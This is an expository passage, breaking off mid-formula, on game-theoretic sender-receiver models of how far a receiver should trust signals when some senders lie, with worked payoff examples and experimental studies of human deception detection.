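# How far agents should heed others' signals when some of them deceive

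## The receiver's problem in a population with liars

Agents learn much of what they know from other agents, some of whom have reasons to mislead them. A buyer listens to a seller, an animal sizes up a rival's display, and a computer program acts on a message from another program. The listener often cannot tell whether the other party is honest, and so whether listening will help or harm it. Game theorists model this as a game between a sender, which gives a signal, and a receiver, which decides what to do with it. A signal is any message or visible act that can change what the receiver believes or does, such as a sentence or a large bet in poker.

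Suppose a sender recommends a deal to a receiver. If the sender is honest, the deal is good and the receiver gains G = 1 by taking it. If the sender is lying, the deal is bad and the receiver loses L = 3 by taking it. Declining gives 0 in either case. A share q of the senders are liars, and every sender recommends taking the deal.

| | Sender is honest (share 1 − q) | Sender lies (share q) |
|---|---|---|
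| Receiver takes the deal | +1 | −3 |
| Receiver declines | 0 | 0 |

The receiver can err by believing a liar and losing 3, or by ignoring an honest sender and missing a gain of 1. The second error is easy to overlook because the receiver ends with 0 and may never learn that the deal was good. If 20 of 100 senders are liars, a receiver that accepts every recommendation loses 60 to the liars, while one that declines every recommendation forgoes 80 from the honest senders. A more suspicious receiver believes fewer liars but ignores more honest senders. The share of liars at which the losses from the two errors are equal, counting forgone gains as losses, depends only on G and L.

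The example makes the receiver's problem easier by assuming that the receiver knows the stakes and the share of liars, and that honest senders are never mistaken and always have a good deal to offer. It also leaves out what the sender earns, which matters when senders can choose whether to lie.

### Lies, deception and honest mistakes

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) uses a simple model to separate several concepts that everyday speech conflates but a receiver has reason to distinguish. A sender observes the state of the world, θ, and sends a message, m. A receiver who has not seen θ then chooses an action. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "θ belongs to the set Θ₀", and such a message is a lie if θ is not in Θ₀. More loosely, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

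This definition does not refer to the audience, the speaker's motives or any harm done. Some philosophers count a statement as a lie only if the speaker also intends to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three criteria affected whether people called a statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The four stories that people most often labelled as lies were the four in which the speaker thought the statement was false.

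Because lying is defined by what the sender believes, an honest error is not a lie. The receiver loses 3 on a bad deal whether the sender recommended it in good faith or lied, so the distinction does not affect the receiver's payoff on a single occasion. It matters afterwards, because an honest sender does not tailor its mistakes to the receiver's habits and has no reason to hide them.

Deception, in Sobel's scheme, concerns what the receiver ends up believing. Write μ(· | m) for the probabilities that the receiver assigns to the possible states after message m. The message is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent some other message n, after which the receiver would have given θ at least some probability, such that

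μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In words, m leaves the receiver with a watered-down version of the belief that n would have produced, and the water is pure falsehood.

The deal example fits the formula. Suppose that q = 0.2, that the receiver knows this, and that the sender is a liar with a bad deal. After the recommendation, the receiver thinks the deal is good with probability 0.8. If the sender had instead warned against the deal and the receiver had believed the warning, the receiver would have been certain that the deal was bad. Its actual belief is 0.2 times that certainty plus 0.8 times the false certainty that the deal is good. The recommendation is therefore deceptive, with p equal to q. The receiver knows the exact share of liars and makes no statistical mistake, but each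 liar it meets still deceives it. Sobel says that a sender does not deceive a rational receiver "on average" but can do so in particular states.

One could dispute this benchmark and instead compare the receiver's belief with the one it held before any message arrived, calling a message deceptive only if it made that belief less accurate. By this standard the liar in the example deceives nobody, because every sender recommends its deal, so the receiver learns nothing from the recommendation and its estimate stays at 0.8. Sobel rejects this alternative, partly because in some situations it would leave a sender no way to avoid deceiving. Sobel's benchmark also seems better for the receiver's purposes, because the receiver lacks information that the sender had and withheld, and a comparison with the earlier belief misses that.

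A sender can lie without deceiving anyone, as when sellers inflate their claims or referees overpraise candidates and the audience expects this and discounts for it. This is known as puffery. A sender can also deceive with true statements, which is known as paltering, for instance by reporting that a deal paid well last year and leaving out that it has since collapsed. A receiver that checks only whether each statement is true can therefore still be deceived.

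Sobel distinguishes damage from deception. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a decision with a higher payoff. The liar's recommendation damages a receiver who takes the deal, since a warning, if believed, would have left it with 0 instead of −3. It does not damage a receiver so cautious that it would decline anyway, even if the recommendation makes that receiver think better of the deal than it should. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, calls a practice deceptive only if it has a material effect on the consumer, which is closer to Sobel's definition of damage than to his definition of deception.

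Senders that mislead for their own gain make the receiver's problem hard, and "liar" is a convenient word for them. This usage is a little looser than Sobel's, since it includes palterers and excludes people who tell harmless or kind lies.

### Responsiveness

If the receiver's beliefs do not depend on the message, then no message can deceive it. Sobel treats this as something that any sensible notion of deception must imply. Such a receiver is fully protected from deception, but it also learns nothing from honest senders. The opposite extreme is the receiver that Sobel calls credulous, which takes each message at its accepted meaning. When a sender lies to it, a credulous receiver assigns zero probability to the truth.

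A receiver's responsiveness is how strongly its action changes with the signals it gets. A receiver that takes a deal with probability 0.9 after a recommendation and 0.1 after a warning is highly responsive, while one that takes it half the time regardless of the signal is not responsive at all.

Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, use "responsiveness" to mean behavioural plasticity, which differs consistently between individuals of one species. Some laboratory rodents, for example, adjust their aggression to the social situation and others do not. Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing (2008), in *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities*, describe a similar split among mice and rats in mazes. Some quickly settle into a routine, ignore small changes and do badly when the maze is altered; others form no routine, react to small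 changes and cope better with a new layout. In their model, a responsive animal gives up some fitness to learn the state of its surroundings and acts on what it learns, while an unresponsive one avoids that loss and behaves the same way in every state.

The comparison with liars is limited, because surroundings of this kind gain nothing from being misread. Other animals are closer to the sender in the deal example. Dingemanse and Wolf also review models in which individuals adjust their behaviour to a partner's physical features, reputation or past conduct. Ratz, Maliqi and colleagues, in *Body size shapes average behaviour, social impact, and social responsiveness*, define social responsiveness as a slope, the change in an individual's behaviour for a given change in a partner's trait. They filmed 1,822 contests among 289 male field crickets, matched each male repeatedly against small and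 large rivals, and measured his aggression by how far he moved towards his rival. Males were less aggressive towards large opponents, and small males reduced their aggression more steeply than large ones did. The evidence for this difference in slopes is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the 95% interval for the difference (0.004 to 0.255 on the study's log scale) only just excludes zero.

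The slope is a property of the receiver, and it is separate from how much a given partner moves others, which Wijnhorst, de Groot and colleagues call social impact in *Decomposing social interactions*. Standard models in this field had used a single coefficient for a whole population's response to its partners. Wijnhorst and colleagues argue that this hides variation in how strongly individuals respond to social signals. The distinction also helps explain lies, which may work because the sender is unusually persuasive or because the receiver is unusually easy to move. The receiver's general responsiveness is at fault only in the second case. The deal differs from the cricket example in one large respect, which is that a sender can say whatever it likes but a cricket cannot make itself bigger to influence a partner.

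### Terms from game theory

A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given how the others behave. In the deal example, the best response is to accept if every sender is honest and to decline if every sender lies. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. When sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, there is always an equilibrium in which all senders say the same thing whatever they know and receivers ignore them. Receivers can't learn anything from the messages, and senders have no reason to change what they say because receivers would ignore that too. Game theorists call this babbling.

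*Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube, 2025) describes two ways to interpret a probability in a strategy. It may describe one individual that randomises, or a population in which fixed fractions of individuals always do different things. So q = 0.2 might mean that every sender lies one time in five, or that one sender in five always lies. The difference doesn't matter to a receiver that meets a stranger only once. It should matter a good deal to a receiver that can consult a *track record*, the observed history of a sender's true and false signals, because if every sender lies equally often, no sender's record will stand out for long.

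*Frequency dependence* means that the payoff of a strategy changes with how common it and its rivals are. Wolf and colleagues illustrate it with animals choosing between two patches of food. An animal that finds out which patch is richer today can go there, but the animals in a patch share its food, so the discovery is worth less when many others have made it too. Lying is clearly frequency-dependent to some extent, since a lie gains the liar nothing unless some receivers act on it.

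*Opponent modelling* means predicting another agent's behaviour and choosing actions based on that prediction. The receiver in the deal example does this crudely when it treats the sender as a random draw from a population in which a share q are liars. It might do better by predicting that this particular sender lies only when the stakes are high. *Theory of mind* is the capacity to reason about what others believe, and its depth is the number of steps of "she thinks that I think" that an agent can follow. On Sobel's account, a sender can lie without theory of mind but needs it to deceive, because deception depends on how the audience will interpret the message.

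Agents can also use these abilities for *exploitation*, which is gaining at another agent's expense by taking advantage of how it responds. An agent's *exploitability* is the most it could lose, relative to its safest strategy, to an opponent that knows its strategy. In the deal example, the safest strategy is to decline, which guarantees 0. A receiver that accepts every deal has an exploitability of 3 per deal whatever the share of liars, even when it is doing very well among honest senders.

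### Three separate questions

When a fixed share of senders lie and the receiver cannot tell one sender from another, it can choose only how far to act on a recommendation. This is a problem of decision under risk, and it does not involve the sender's reasoning.

The problem changes when the receiver can check, meaning that it can give up some of its payoff to learn about the individual it faces. McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2009) built a game around this choice in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*. A first player decides whether to trust a second. Without trust, both get s. With trust, both get r if the partner cooperates, but if the partner defects, it gets 1 and the first player gets nothing, where 0 < s < r < 1. If s = 0.6 and r = 0.8, the first player gains 0.2 by trusting a cooperator and loses 0.6 by trusting a defector, so the stakes are one-fifth of those in the deal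 example. Each partner has its own probability of cooperating, anywhere from 0 to 1. Before deciding, the first player may give up c to see n of the partner's earlier decisions, and can then trust only if at least k of them were cooperative. Partners in this game send no message, but the first player still faces the receiver's new problem of deciding whether the information is worth c and how much cooperation to require before trusting.

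When liars adapt, q can no longer be treated as given. In the game of McNamara and colleagues, a trusted defector earns 1 and a trusted cooperator only r, so anyone who is trusted is tempted to defect. How many senders lie and how receivers should behave then depend on each other. A sender may also adapt to a particular receiver if it can work out that receiver's decision rule. For example, if a receiver trusts anyone with three honest recommendations on record, a patient liar has a reason to make three honest recommendations first.

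## How much a signal is worth at a given share of liars

When the share of liars is fixed, the receiver's rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the receiver uses what the sender said to revise the probability that the deal is good.

### The break-even share

In the deal example, honest senders recommend good deals and liars recommend bad ones, so a recommended deal is good with probability 1 − q. A receiver that takes it gains on average

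(1 − q)G − qL,

which is positive as long as q is below G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 3, this break-even share is 0.25. At q = 0.2 the receiver gains 0.2 on an average recommendation, and at q = 0.3 it loses 0.2. Each extra percentage point of liars costs it 0.04, because in one more case out of a hundred a loss of 3 replaces a gain of 1.

A receiver that can only take or decline should take every recommended deal when the share of liars is below break-even, and none when it is above. Taking only some of them does worse. If q is 0.2 and the receiver takes 80% of recommended deals, to match the share of honest senders, it averages 0.16 instead of 0.2. At q = 0.3, it should refuse even though 70% of senders are honest. The honest majority it needs depends on the stakes. If L were 1, it should accept recommendations until half the senders lied, and if L were 9, only until a tenth did.

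So far every sender has recommended its deal. Suppose instead that half of all deals are good, that senders can say "good" or "bad", and that liars always say the opposite of the truth. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(good | "good") = ½(1 − q) / [½(1 − q) + ½q] = 1 − q,

and the break-even share stays at 0.25. A receiver that heard nothing would decline, since an average deal is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1. The signal is therefore worth whatever it lets the receiver earn above 0. Half of the messages are "good", and each of these is worth 1 − 4q, so a meeting with a sender is worth ½(1 − 4q) on average. That is 0.5 when nobody lies and 0.1 when a fifth of senders do, which means that a fifth of liars wipes out four-fifths of the signal's value.

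The limit also depends on how common good deals are. If p is the share of good deals, the receiver should act on "good" when

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − q)/q] > L/G.

If only a quarter of deals are good, the break-even share of liars drops from 0.25 to 0.1. Honest senders then have few good deals to report and liars have many bad ones to recommend, so liars make up a larger share of recommendations than of senders.

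### When honest senders make mistakes

Now let honest senders be right only 90% of the time, with half of all deals good as before. Liars have equally imperfect information and say the opposite of what it suggests. A recommended deal is then good with probability

0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q.

The receiver breaks even when a recommended deal is good with probability L/(G + L) = 0.75, which happens at q = 0.1875. Honest senders' errors reduce the share of liars the receiver can tolerate. Even with no liars, an average recommendation is worth only 0.6, and if honest senders were right less than 75% of the time, the receiver should decline every deal.

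Better-informed liars do more damage. A liar that inverts flawed information tells the truth by accident one time in ten. If liars know the true state of the deal and honest senders do not, liars never tell the truth by accident. The probability that a recommended deal is good then falls to 0.9(1 − q), and the limit on q is 0.17.

Many liars do not invert anything. A seller who wants a sale says "good" about every deal, including the good ones. With honest senders who are right 90% of the time, a recommended deal is then good with probability

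(0.9 + 0.1q) / (1 + q),

and trust pays until q reaches about 0.23. The limit is higher because half of these liars' deals happen to be good. This kind of liar also leaves the other message alone. Only honest senders ever say "bad", so a warning is right 90% of the time whatever q is, whereas inverting liars make warnings and recommendations equally doubtful. A receiver that knows what liars want it to do can therefore keep trusting messages that push the other way.

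The table gives the share of liars below which it pays to take a recommended deal.

| What liars say | Honest senders always right | Honest senders right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the truth, which they know | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| The opposite of what they believe, with the same accuracy as honest senders | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Always "good" | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A receiver that knows q can thus still decide wrongly if it is wrong about what liars do. At q = 0.2, for example, it should act on a recommendation if liars call everything "good", but ignore it if they report the opposite of the truth.

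### When most senders lie

Suppose again that liars invert information as accurate as that of honest senders. At q = 0.5, a recommended deal is good with probability 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is what the receiver believed before hearing anything, so the signal is worthless. When q is above 0.5, the signal is informative again, but its meaning is reversed. If 90% of senders invert, a recommended deal is good with probability 0.18 and a deal the sender warns against is good with probability 0.82, so the receiver should take the deals it is warned against.

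Reversing the message benefits the receiver only when q exceeds 0.81. Between 0.19 and 0.81, the receiver declines whatever it hears, although the message changes its estimate at every share except 0.5. If liars know the truth and honest senders are right 90% of the time, the message becomes uninformative earlier, at q = 0.44. Senders who say "good" about everything never produce a reversal. As their share approaches 1, the receiver's estimate after a recommendation falls back to the 50% it started with.

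All this assumes that liars keep inverting their signals even after receivers have learned to take those signals to mean the opposite. That is plausible only while q and the liars' habits are fixed.

### Graded responses

Receivers often choose an amount, such as how much money to put into a deal, and can then give a signal partial weight. Let θ, with variance σ², be the right investment minus the average one, and let the receiver's loss be the squared difference between its investment and the right one. An honest sender reports θ exactly. After hearing a message m, the receiver invests w × m more than average, where the weight w is its responsiveness.

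The simplest liars send a random message with the same distribution as the truth, so the receiver can't tell their messages from honest ones. Whatever the message m is, the receiver thinks it is exactly right with probability 1 − q and irrelevant with probability q. If it is irrelevant, the best guess is the average, 0. The best weight on m is therefore 1 − q. If a fifth of senders lie and the message is 10 above average, the receiver should choose 8 above average.

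The best weight falls smoothly as the share of liars, q, rises. It reaches 0 only when everybody lies, so the receiver should give messages some weight at any lower share. Moderate errors in the weight add little to the loss. At q = 0.2, the average loss is 0.40σ² with full trust, 0.36σ² with the best weight, and σ² if the receiver ignores every message. At q = 0.5, full trust is as bad as ignoring everyone, while a weight of one half cuts the loss to 0.75σ². These figures depend on the squared loss, which treats investing too much and investing too little as equally bad, unlike the payoffs in the original deal.

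Liars may instead exaggerate. Let each liar report θ + b, where the bias b is the same for all of them and does not depend on θ. The average message is then qb too high, and the receiver should start by subtracting that amount. What remains varies with variance σ² + q(1 − q)b². The part σ² reflects the truth, and the rest arises because the receiver cannot tell which messages contain the bias. The best weight on the corrected message, among rules that use one weight for all messages, is the ratio

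σ² / [σ² + q(1 − q)b²].

If the bias is twice the standard deviation of the truth (b = 2σ), the best weight is 0.61 when a fifth of senders exaggerate, 0.5 when half do, 0.74 when nine-tenths do and 1 when all do. The harm comes from the mixture of honest and exaggerating senders, so if everybody adds the same b, the receiver can subtract it and lose nothing. A receiver that knows the whole distribution of θ can do somewhat better by discounting very high messages more than the rest, since they are more likely to come from liars.

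Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, reaches a similar conclusion for senders who choose how much to exaggerate. In that model, a sender wants the receiver to think its type (its private information, a number between 0 and 1) is higher than it is, and incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In equilibrium, almost every sender inflates its claim and receivers discount for it, so they would underestimate a sender who told the truth. Honest senders in a mixed population are underestimated too, because the receiver also subtracts qb from their messages.

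In Kartik's model, the receiver can correct for shared exaggeration only while senders have room to exaggerate. Because the message scale has a top, senders with high types crowd onto the highest messages, where the receiver can no longer tell them apart.

### When the receiver does not know the share of liars

For a single deal, a receiver that is unsure of q can use the average of its estimates. The payoff from taking a recommended deal changes linearly with q, so the spread of the estimates makes no difference. A receiver certain that q is 0.2 and one that thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 should both accept, and both expect to gain 0.2.

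The two receivers differ if more deals follow from the same population. The one that already knows q has nothing to learn about it. If the other found out that q was 0, it would earn 1 per deal, and if it found out that q was 0.4, it would decline and avoid a loss of 0.6 per deal. Knowing which is true would therefore raise its average from 0.2 to 0.5 per deal.

A deal that looks bad on its own can be worth taking for what it reveals about q. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. The average is 0.3, so a receiver offered one deal should decline. A receiver that expects two deals, from different senders in the same population, should take the first. If it turns out badly, q must be 0.6 and the receiver declines the second. If it turns out well, which happens 70% of the time, the average estimate of q drops to 0.17 and the second deal is worth 0.31. On average, the first deal loses 0.2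 and the second gains 0.22, for a profit of 0.02. A receiver that always declines never gets this evidence and can remain too suspicious indefinitely.

A surprising message is evidence about the sender as well as about the deal. If only a tenth of deals are good and a fifth of senders invert the truth, a deal that a sender calls good is still bad 69% of the time. The probability that the sender is a liar therefore also rises, from 20% to 69%. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), agents face this ambiguity constantly because they talk only about how honest various agents are. Whether an agent treats an unexpected opinion as news or as attempted deception depends partly on how honest it already thinks the speaker is. Liars exploit this by repeating the listener's own belief in slightly altered form.

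*The impact of misinformation on consumer choices* (Knapp and Stelzeneder, 2026) tested whether people decide much better when they are told q. The experiment used 200 envelopes, half containing $5 and half empty. A sender with a full envelope automatically labelled it as containing $5. A sender with an empty one could admit that it was empty or claim that it held $5, and earned $3 if the receiver opened it. Of the senders with empty envelopes, 57% lied, so an envelope labelled "$5" contained the money with probability 1/(1 + 0.57), or about 0.64. This is the formula for liars who always say "good" and honest senders who make no errors.

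The 365 receivers named the lowest price at which they would sell an envelope with the "$5" label unopened. They then did the same for a lottery ticket that had the same chance of winning but involved no lies. Knapp and Stelzeneder measured each person's error as the gap between the two prices. Some receivers learned the share of liars, some got a slider that converted any estimate of that share into a probability for the envelope, some got both and the rest got neither. None of this help significantly reduced errors in the sample as a whole, although some of it did among men, the highly educated and people who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection. People can apparently misprice a doubtful message even when they know the share of liars and have a tool for applying it. An educational intervention did help in an online experiment by Akesson and colleagues, which Knapp and Stelzeneder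 cite. Fake reviews in that experiment cost buyers about 12 cents per dollar spent, and the intervention removed nearly half of that loss.

Receivers who have to estimate q themselves may also rely on misleading cues. *Truth and Trust in Communication* describes an experiment in which some pairs did a competitive exercise and others a cooperative one before an informed adviser sent a message to a decision maker. Advisers were equally honest after either exercise, but decision makers trusted the advice less after the competitive one, so at least some of them were responding to a difference in honesty that did not exist.

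### How readily people believe

A Bayesian receiver starts by estimating how likely a lie is, but according to truth-default theory, people usually don't consider the question. Levine (2021), who developed the theory, argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people passively accept what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their rate of lie detection is close to zero.

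Experiments that ask people to spot lies measure truth-bias, a tendency to judge messages true whether or not they are. They do not measure the default, because a question about honesty is itself a trigger. Warning people that they may hear lies reduces the bias without removing it. Suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and Levine reports that the gains and losses average out. Language models may also have this bias. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found more of it in the models of that time than in people, though less in reasoning models than in other models.

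Levine thinks believing others by default is a good policy, since trust is "highly advantageous" where most people are honest and being duped does little harm. The break-even rule gives the same result when q and L are both small. The argument is weaker where losses are large. A habit of believing that serves people well in conversation would lose them money in the deal example once a quarter of senders lied, unless the high stakes made them suspicious.

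What Levine (2014) calls the truth–lie base rate is the proportion of honest and deceptive messages in a setting, which is to say 1 − q and q. The Park–Levine model connects it to accuracy. If a judge correctly believes a share T of true messages and correctly rejects a share D of lies, the share of all judgements that are correct is

T(1 − q) + Dq = T − (T − D)q.

If a judge's accuracy on truths and its accuracy on lies stay the same whatever the share of liars, its overall accuracy is a linear function of the proportion of true messages. A truth-biased judge is more accurate on truths than on lies, so its overall accuracy rises with that proportion. For example, a judge who believes 70% of truths and 60% of lies is right 70% of the time when all messages are true, 55% when half are lies and 40% when all are lies.

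The equation is only arithmetic, and the prediction is that T and D stay constant as q changes. A receiver that knew q but had no other way to tell lies from truths would believe everything when q was below 0.5 and nothing when it was above. Its accuracy would form a V, falling to 50% at q = 0.5 and then rising again. People do not seem to behave like that. Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the proportion of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the proportion of true messages, with an average correlation of 0.61, whether judges talked to the sender or only watched. Levine and Park (2017), in *The effects of truth–lie base-rates on deception detection accuracy in Korea*, report the same pattern among Korean students who watched videos of American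 students denying that they had cheated.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a receiver does, because it counts both kinds of error equally. At q = 0.4, a receiver is right 60% of the time if it believes every recommendation, but it loses an average of 0.6 per deal, whereas if it believes none, it is right 40% of the time and loses nothing.

The usual design of these studies may also make people look more gullible than they are. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes a 50–50 mix of truths and lies as ubiquitous in the field, but Levine holds that lies are much rarer in most human communication. People used to mostly honest communication will seem too trusting if they judge statements in the laboratory the same way.

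Street's (2015) account, *ALIED*, is closer to Bayes' theorem. It treats people as adaptive lie detectors who rely on clues about the particular statement when those clues are good and otherwise fall back on what they know about the setting. Since most people are honest most of the time and most clues to lying are weak, they usually end up believing. On this account, truth-bias is an estimate of q, whereas in Levine's truth-default theory people believe by default, without needing an estimate. The two theories disagree most clearly about settings where lies are common and the receiver knows it. Street's account predicts that belief will fall as honesty falls, and can even become a bias towards disbelief, while truth-default theory predicts that some truth-bias will survive.

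An experiment in which receivers did know q fits the adaptive account fairly well, though it tested only one value of q. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded a video about a real news event and another about an event they had made up. They earned $10 if a receiver believed the video. The 193 receivers each watched 20 videos, knew that half of the whole set was false, and earned $5 if they judged a randomly chosen one correctly. They believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. They therefore judged about 54% of the videos to be true, close to the actual 50%, but could hardly tell the true ones from the false.

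Such weak judgement would help little in the deal example. If a receiver accepted only the recommendations it believed, and believed honest senders and liars at these rates, its break-even share would rise from 0.25 to about 0.26. Levine argues that people do much better when they can weigh what was said against evidence, which usually requires checking.

### Over-trust in sender-receiver experiments

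Economists usually compare receivers with an equilibrium in which both sides care only about money, and by that standard people trust too much. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) found that senders' messages revealed more about the truth than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on them more. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants in games with three and five possible states of the world. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments and confirms that people transmit less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, as theory predicts, but still more than the predicted amount. Senders tend to exaggerate by adding an amount to the true number, much like the liars who add b, so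 receivers can work out more than they could in equilibrium.

Comparing people's choices with equilibrium can make sensible trust look like a mistake. In *Do Liars Believe?*, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) had 60 people play both sender and receiver. The state was good or bad with equal probability, and only the sender saw it. The receiver could keep $10 or invest it for a return of $18 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. The sender earned $13 if the receiver invested and nothing otherwise, so the sender always wanted investment. In equilibrium, the messages carry no information and investing returns $9 on average, so a risk-neutral receiver keeps the $10.

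60% of senders said "good" in the bad state, and 67% of receivers invested after hearing "good". Since all but one sender also said "good" in the good state, the chance of the good state after hearing "good" was 62%, and investing was worth about $11.20. The receivers who invested trusted the message more than they would in equilibrium and earned more on average as a result. With these payoffs, investing after hearing "good" would have been worthwhile until 80% of senders lied in the bad state.

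However, only 21 of the 40 people who invested held beliefs under which investing had the higher expected payoff, although participants' guesses about how others would behave were close to the truth on average. Sheremeta and Shields found that concern for other people's payoffs helped explain the choices, which makes sense when an investment gives the sender $13. A receiver that invests partly out of generosity responds to signals more than its beliefs about lying justify, and in a population with more liars it would keep losing money by doing so.

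Receivers gained by trusting senders because senders lied less than a purely selfish sender would. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia found that one reason was that senders greatly overestimated the advantage of telling the truth. They expected receivers to believe 67% of true videos and 51% of false ones. In a further experiment with 276 senders, a false video paid twice as much as a true one. When senders were paid only if a receiver believed them, 33% lied, compared with 81% when they were paid regardless.

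## When it pays to find out who is lying

A receiver can often check a signal before accepting or declining. For example, a buyer can pay for an inspection, and a lender can buy a credit report. Such checks take money or time, so the receiver needs to know how much the result would improve its decision.

### The value of knowing a sender's type

Suppose that a receiver in the deal example can learn for certain whether the sender is honest. It then takes honest senders' deals, declines liars' deals and earns (1 − q)G on average. What it gains by knowing depends on what it would have done otherwise. Below the break-even share of liars, it would have accepted every recommendation, so knowing saves it the losses to liars, which average qL. Above the break-even share, it would have declined everything, so knowing lets it take the honest senders' deals, worth (1 − q)G on average. The value of knowing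 the sender's type is therefore the smaller of these two amounts:

V = min[qL, (1 − q)G].

V is zero when nobody lies and when everybody lies, because the receiver already knows what it would find. V peaks at the break-even share, q = G/(G + L), where it equals GL/(G + L). At that share, accepting everything and declining everything both earn 0, so the receiver has no reason to prefer either without checking. With G = 1 and L = 3, V peaks at 0.75 when q = 0.25.

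Because the loss from trusting a liar (L) is larger than the gain from trusting an honest sender (G), the value of knowing the sender's type (V) rises steeply and then falls slowly as the share of liars grows. V is 0.15 when 5% of senders lie and 0.4 when 60% do. Even when many senders lie, a check can let the receiver accept honest senders' deals that it would otherwise decline.

If a check costs c, it pays when qL and (1 − q)G are both greater than c, which means that

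c/L < q < 1 − c/G.

At a cost of 0.3, checking is worthwhile when q is between 0.3/3 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In this example, a check that costs more than 0.75 is never worthwhile. Larger stakes widen the range. If G and L were both ten times as large and the cost stayed at 0.3, checking would be worthwhile for any q between 0.01 and 0.97.

In the formula, q should be the receiver's estimate of the chance that the sender it faces is a liar. If it thinks one sender has a 2% chance of being a liar and another has a 30% chance, it should check only the second. L is the average loss on a liar's deal. If liars call every deal good and half of their deals are good, a liar's deal loses only 1 on average, because half lose 3 and half gain 1. A check is then worth at most 0.5, and it reaches that value when half of the senders recommending a deal are liars.

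### Checks that make mistakes

Now suppose that the check catches 80% of liars but also wrongly flags 10% of honest senders. A receiver that checks everyone and deals only with the senders it has not flagged earns

(1 − q) × 0.9 × 1 − q × 0.2 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.6 − 1.5q.

Accepting everyone without a check earns 1 − 4q, so checking is better when 2.5q is more than 0.4, or q is above 0.16. Declining everything earns 0, so checking is better when q is below 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The errors narrow the range of q in which checking is the best option from 0.1–0.7 to 0.16–0.40.

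| Share of liars | Accept everyone | Perfect check at 0.3 | Imperfect check at 0.3 | Decline everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −1.80 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |

Even if it were free, this check would be useless when q is below 0.04 or above 0.6, because the result could not change what the receiver does. When very few senders lie, most flagged senders are honest, and the receiver should accept their deals anyway. When most senders lie, so many liars pass the check that the receiver should decline even a sender that has passed.

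At the break-even share, an imperfect check is worth the perfect check's 0.75 multiplied by the difference between the two flagging rates. Here that difference is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the check is worth about 0.53 before subtracting its cost. By the same calculation, the unaided judgement of the receivers in Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's video experiment would be worth at most 0.03 per deal.

The value of q also affects whether it is more useful to catch more liars or to flag fewer honest senders. At q = 0.2, catching another 10% of the liars gains 0.06 per deal, while leaving another 10% of the honest senders unflagged gains 0.08. Above q = 0.25, catching more liars gains more.

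### Trying a sender out

A receiver that will get several deals from the same sender can also learn the sender's type by taking the first deal and seeing how it turns out. If types are fixed, this trial costs the receiver qL on average, because it loses L when the sender is a liar. Paying c for a check first is better only if c is less than qL. Suppose the check costs 0.3. At q = 0.2, a trial costs 0.6 on average, so the receiver should check. At q = 0.05, a trial costs only 0.15 on average, so it is the better choice.

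The prospect of further deals makes both methods worthwhile even when liars are much more common. With ten deals to come, a trial is worth the risk if 10(1 − q) > 3q, which holds up to q = 0.77. A perfect check that costs 0.3 is worthwhile up to q = 0.97. But trials fail if a liar can afford to offer a good deal first, or if the receiver can't easily tell whether the deal it took was good.

### Checking a partner's past behaviour

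So far the share of liars has been fixed. In the trust game of McNamara and colleagues, it evolves along with the receivers' habits. Both players get s if the first player doesn't trust the second, and r if the first trusts and the second cooperates. If the second player defects after being trusted, it gets 1 and the first gets nothing. Trusting a partner that cooperates with probability p therefore earns the first player pr on average, which is more than s when p is greater than s/r.

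First players come in three kinds. Accepters always trust and rejecters never do. Samplers pay c to see n of the partner's past decisions and trust it if at least k of them were cooperative. The chance that a sampler trusts a partner of type p is the binomial probability of k or more successes in n trials:

a(k, p) = Σ [n!/(x!(n − x)!)] pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed over x from k to n.

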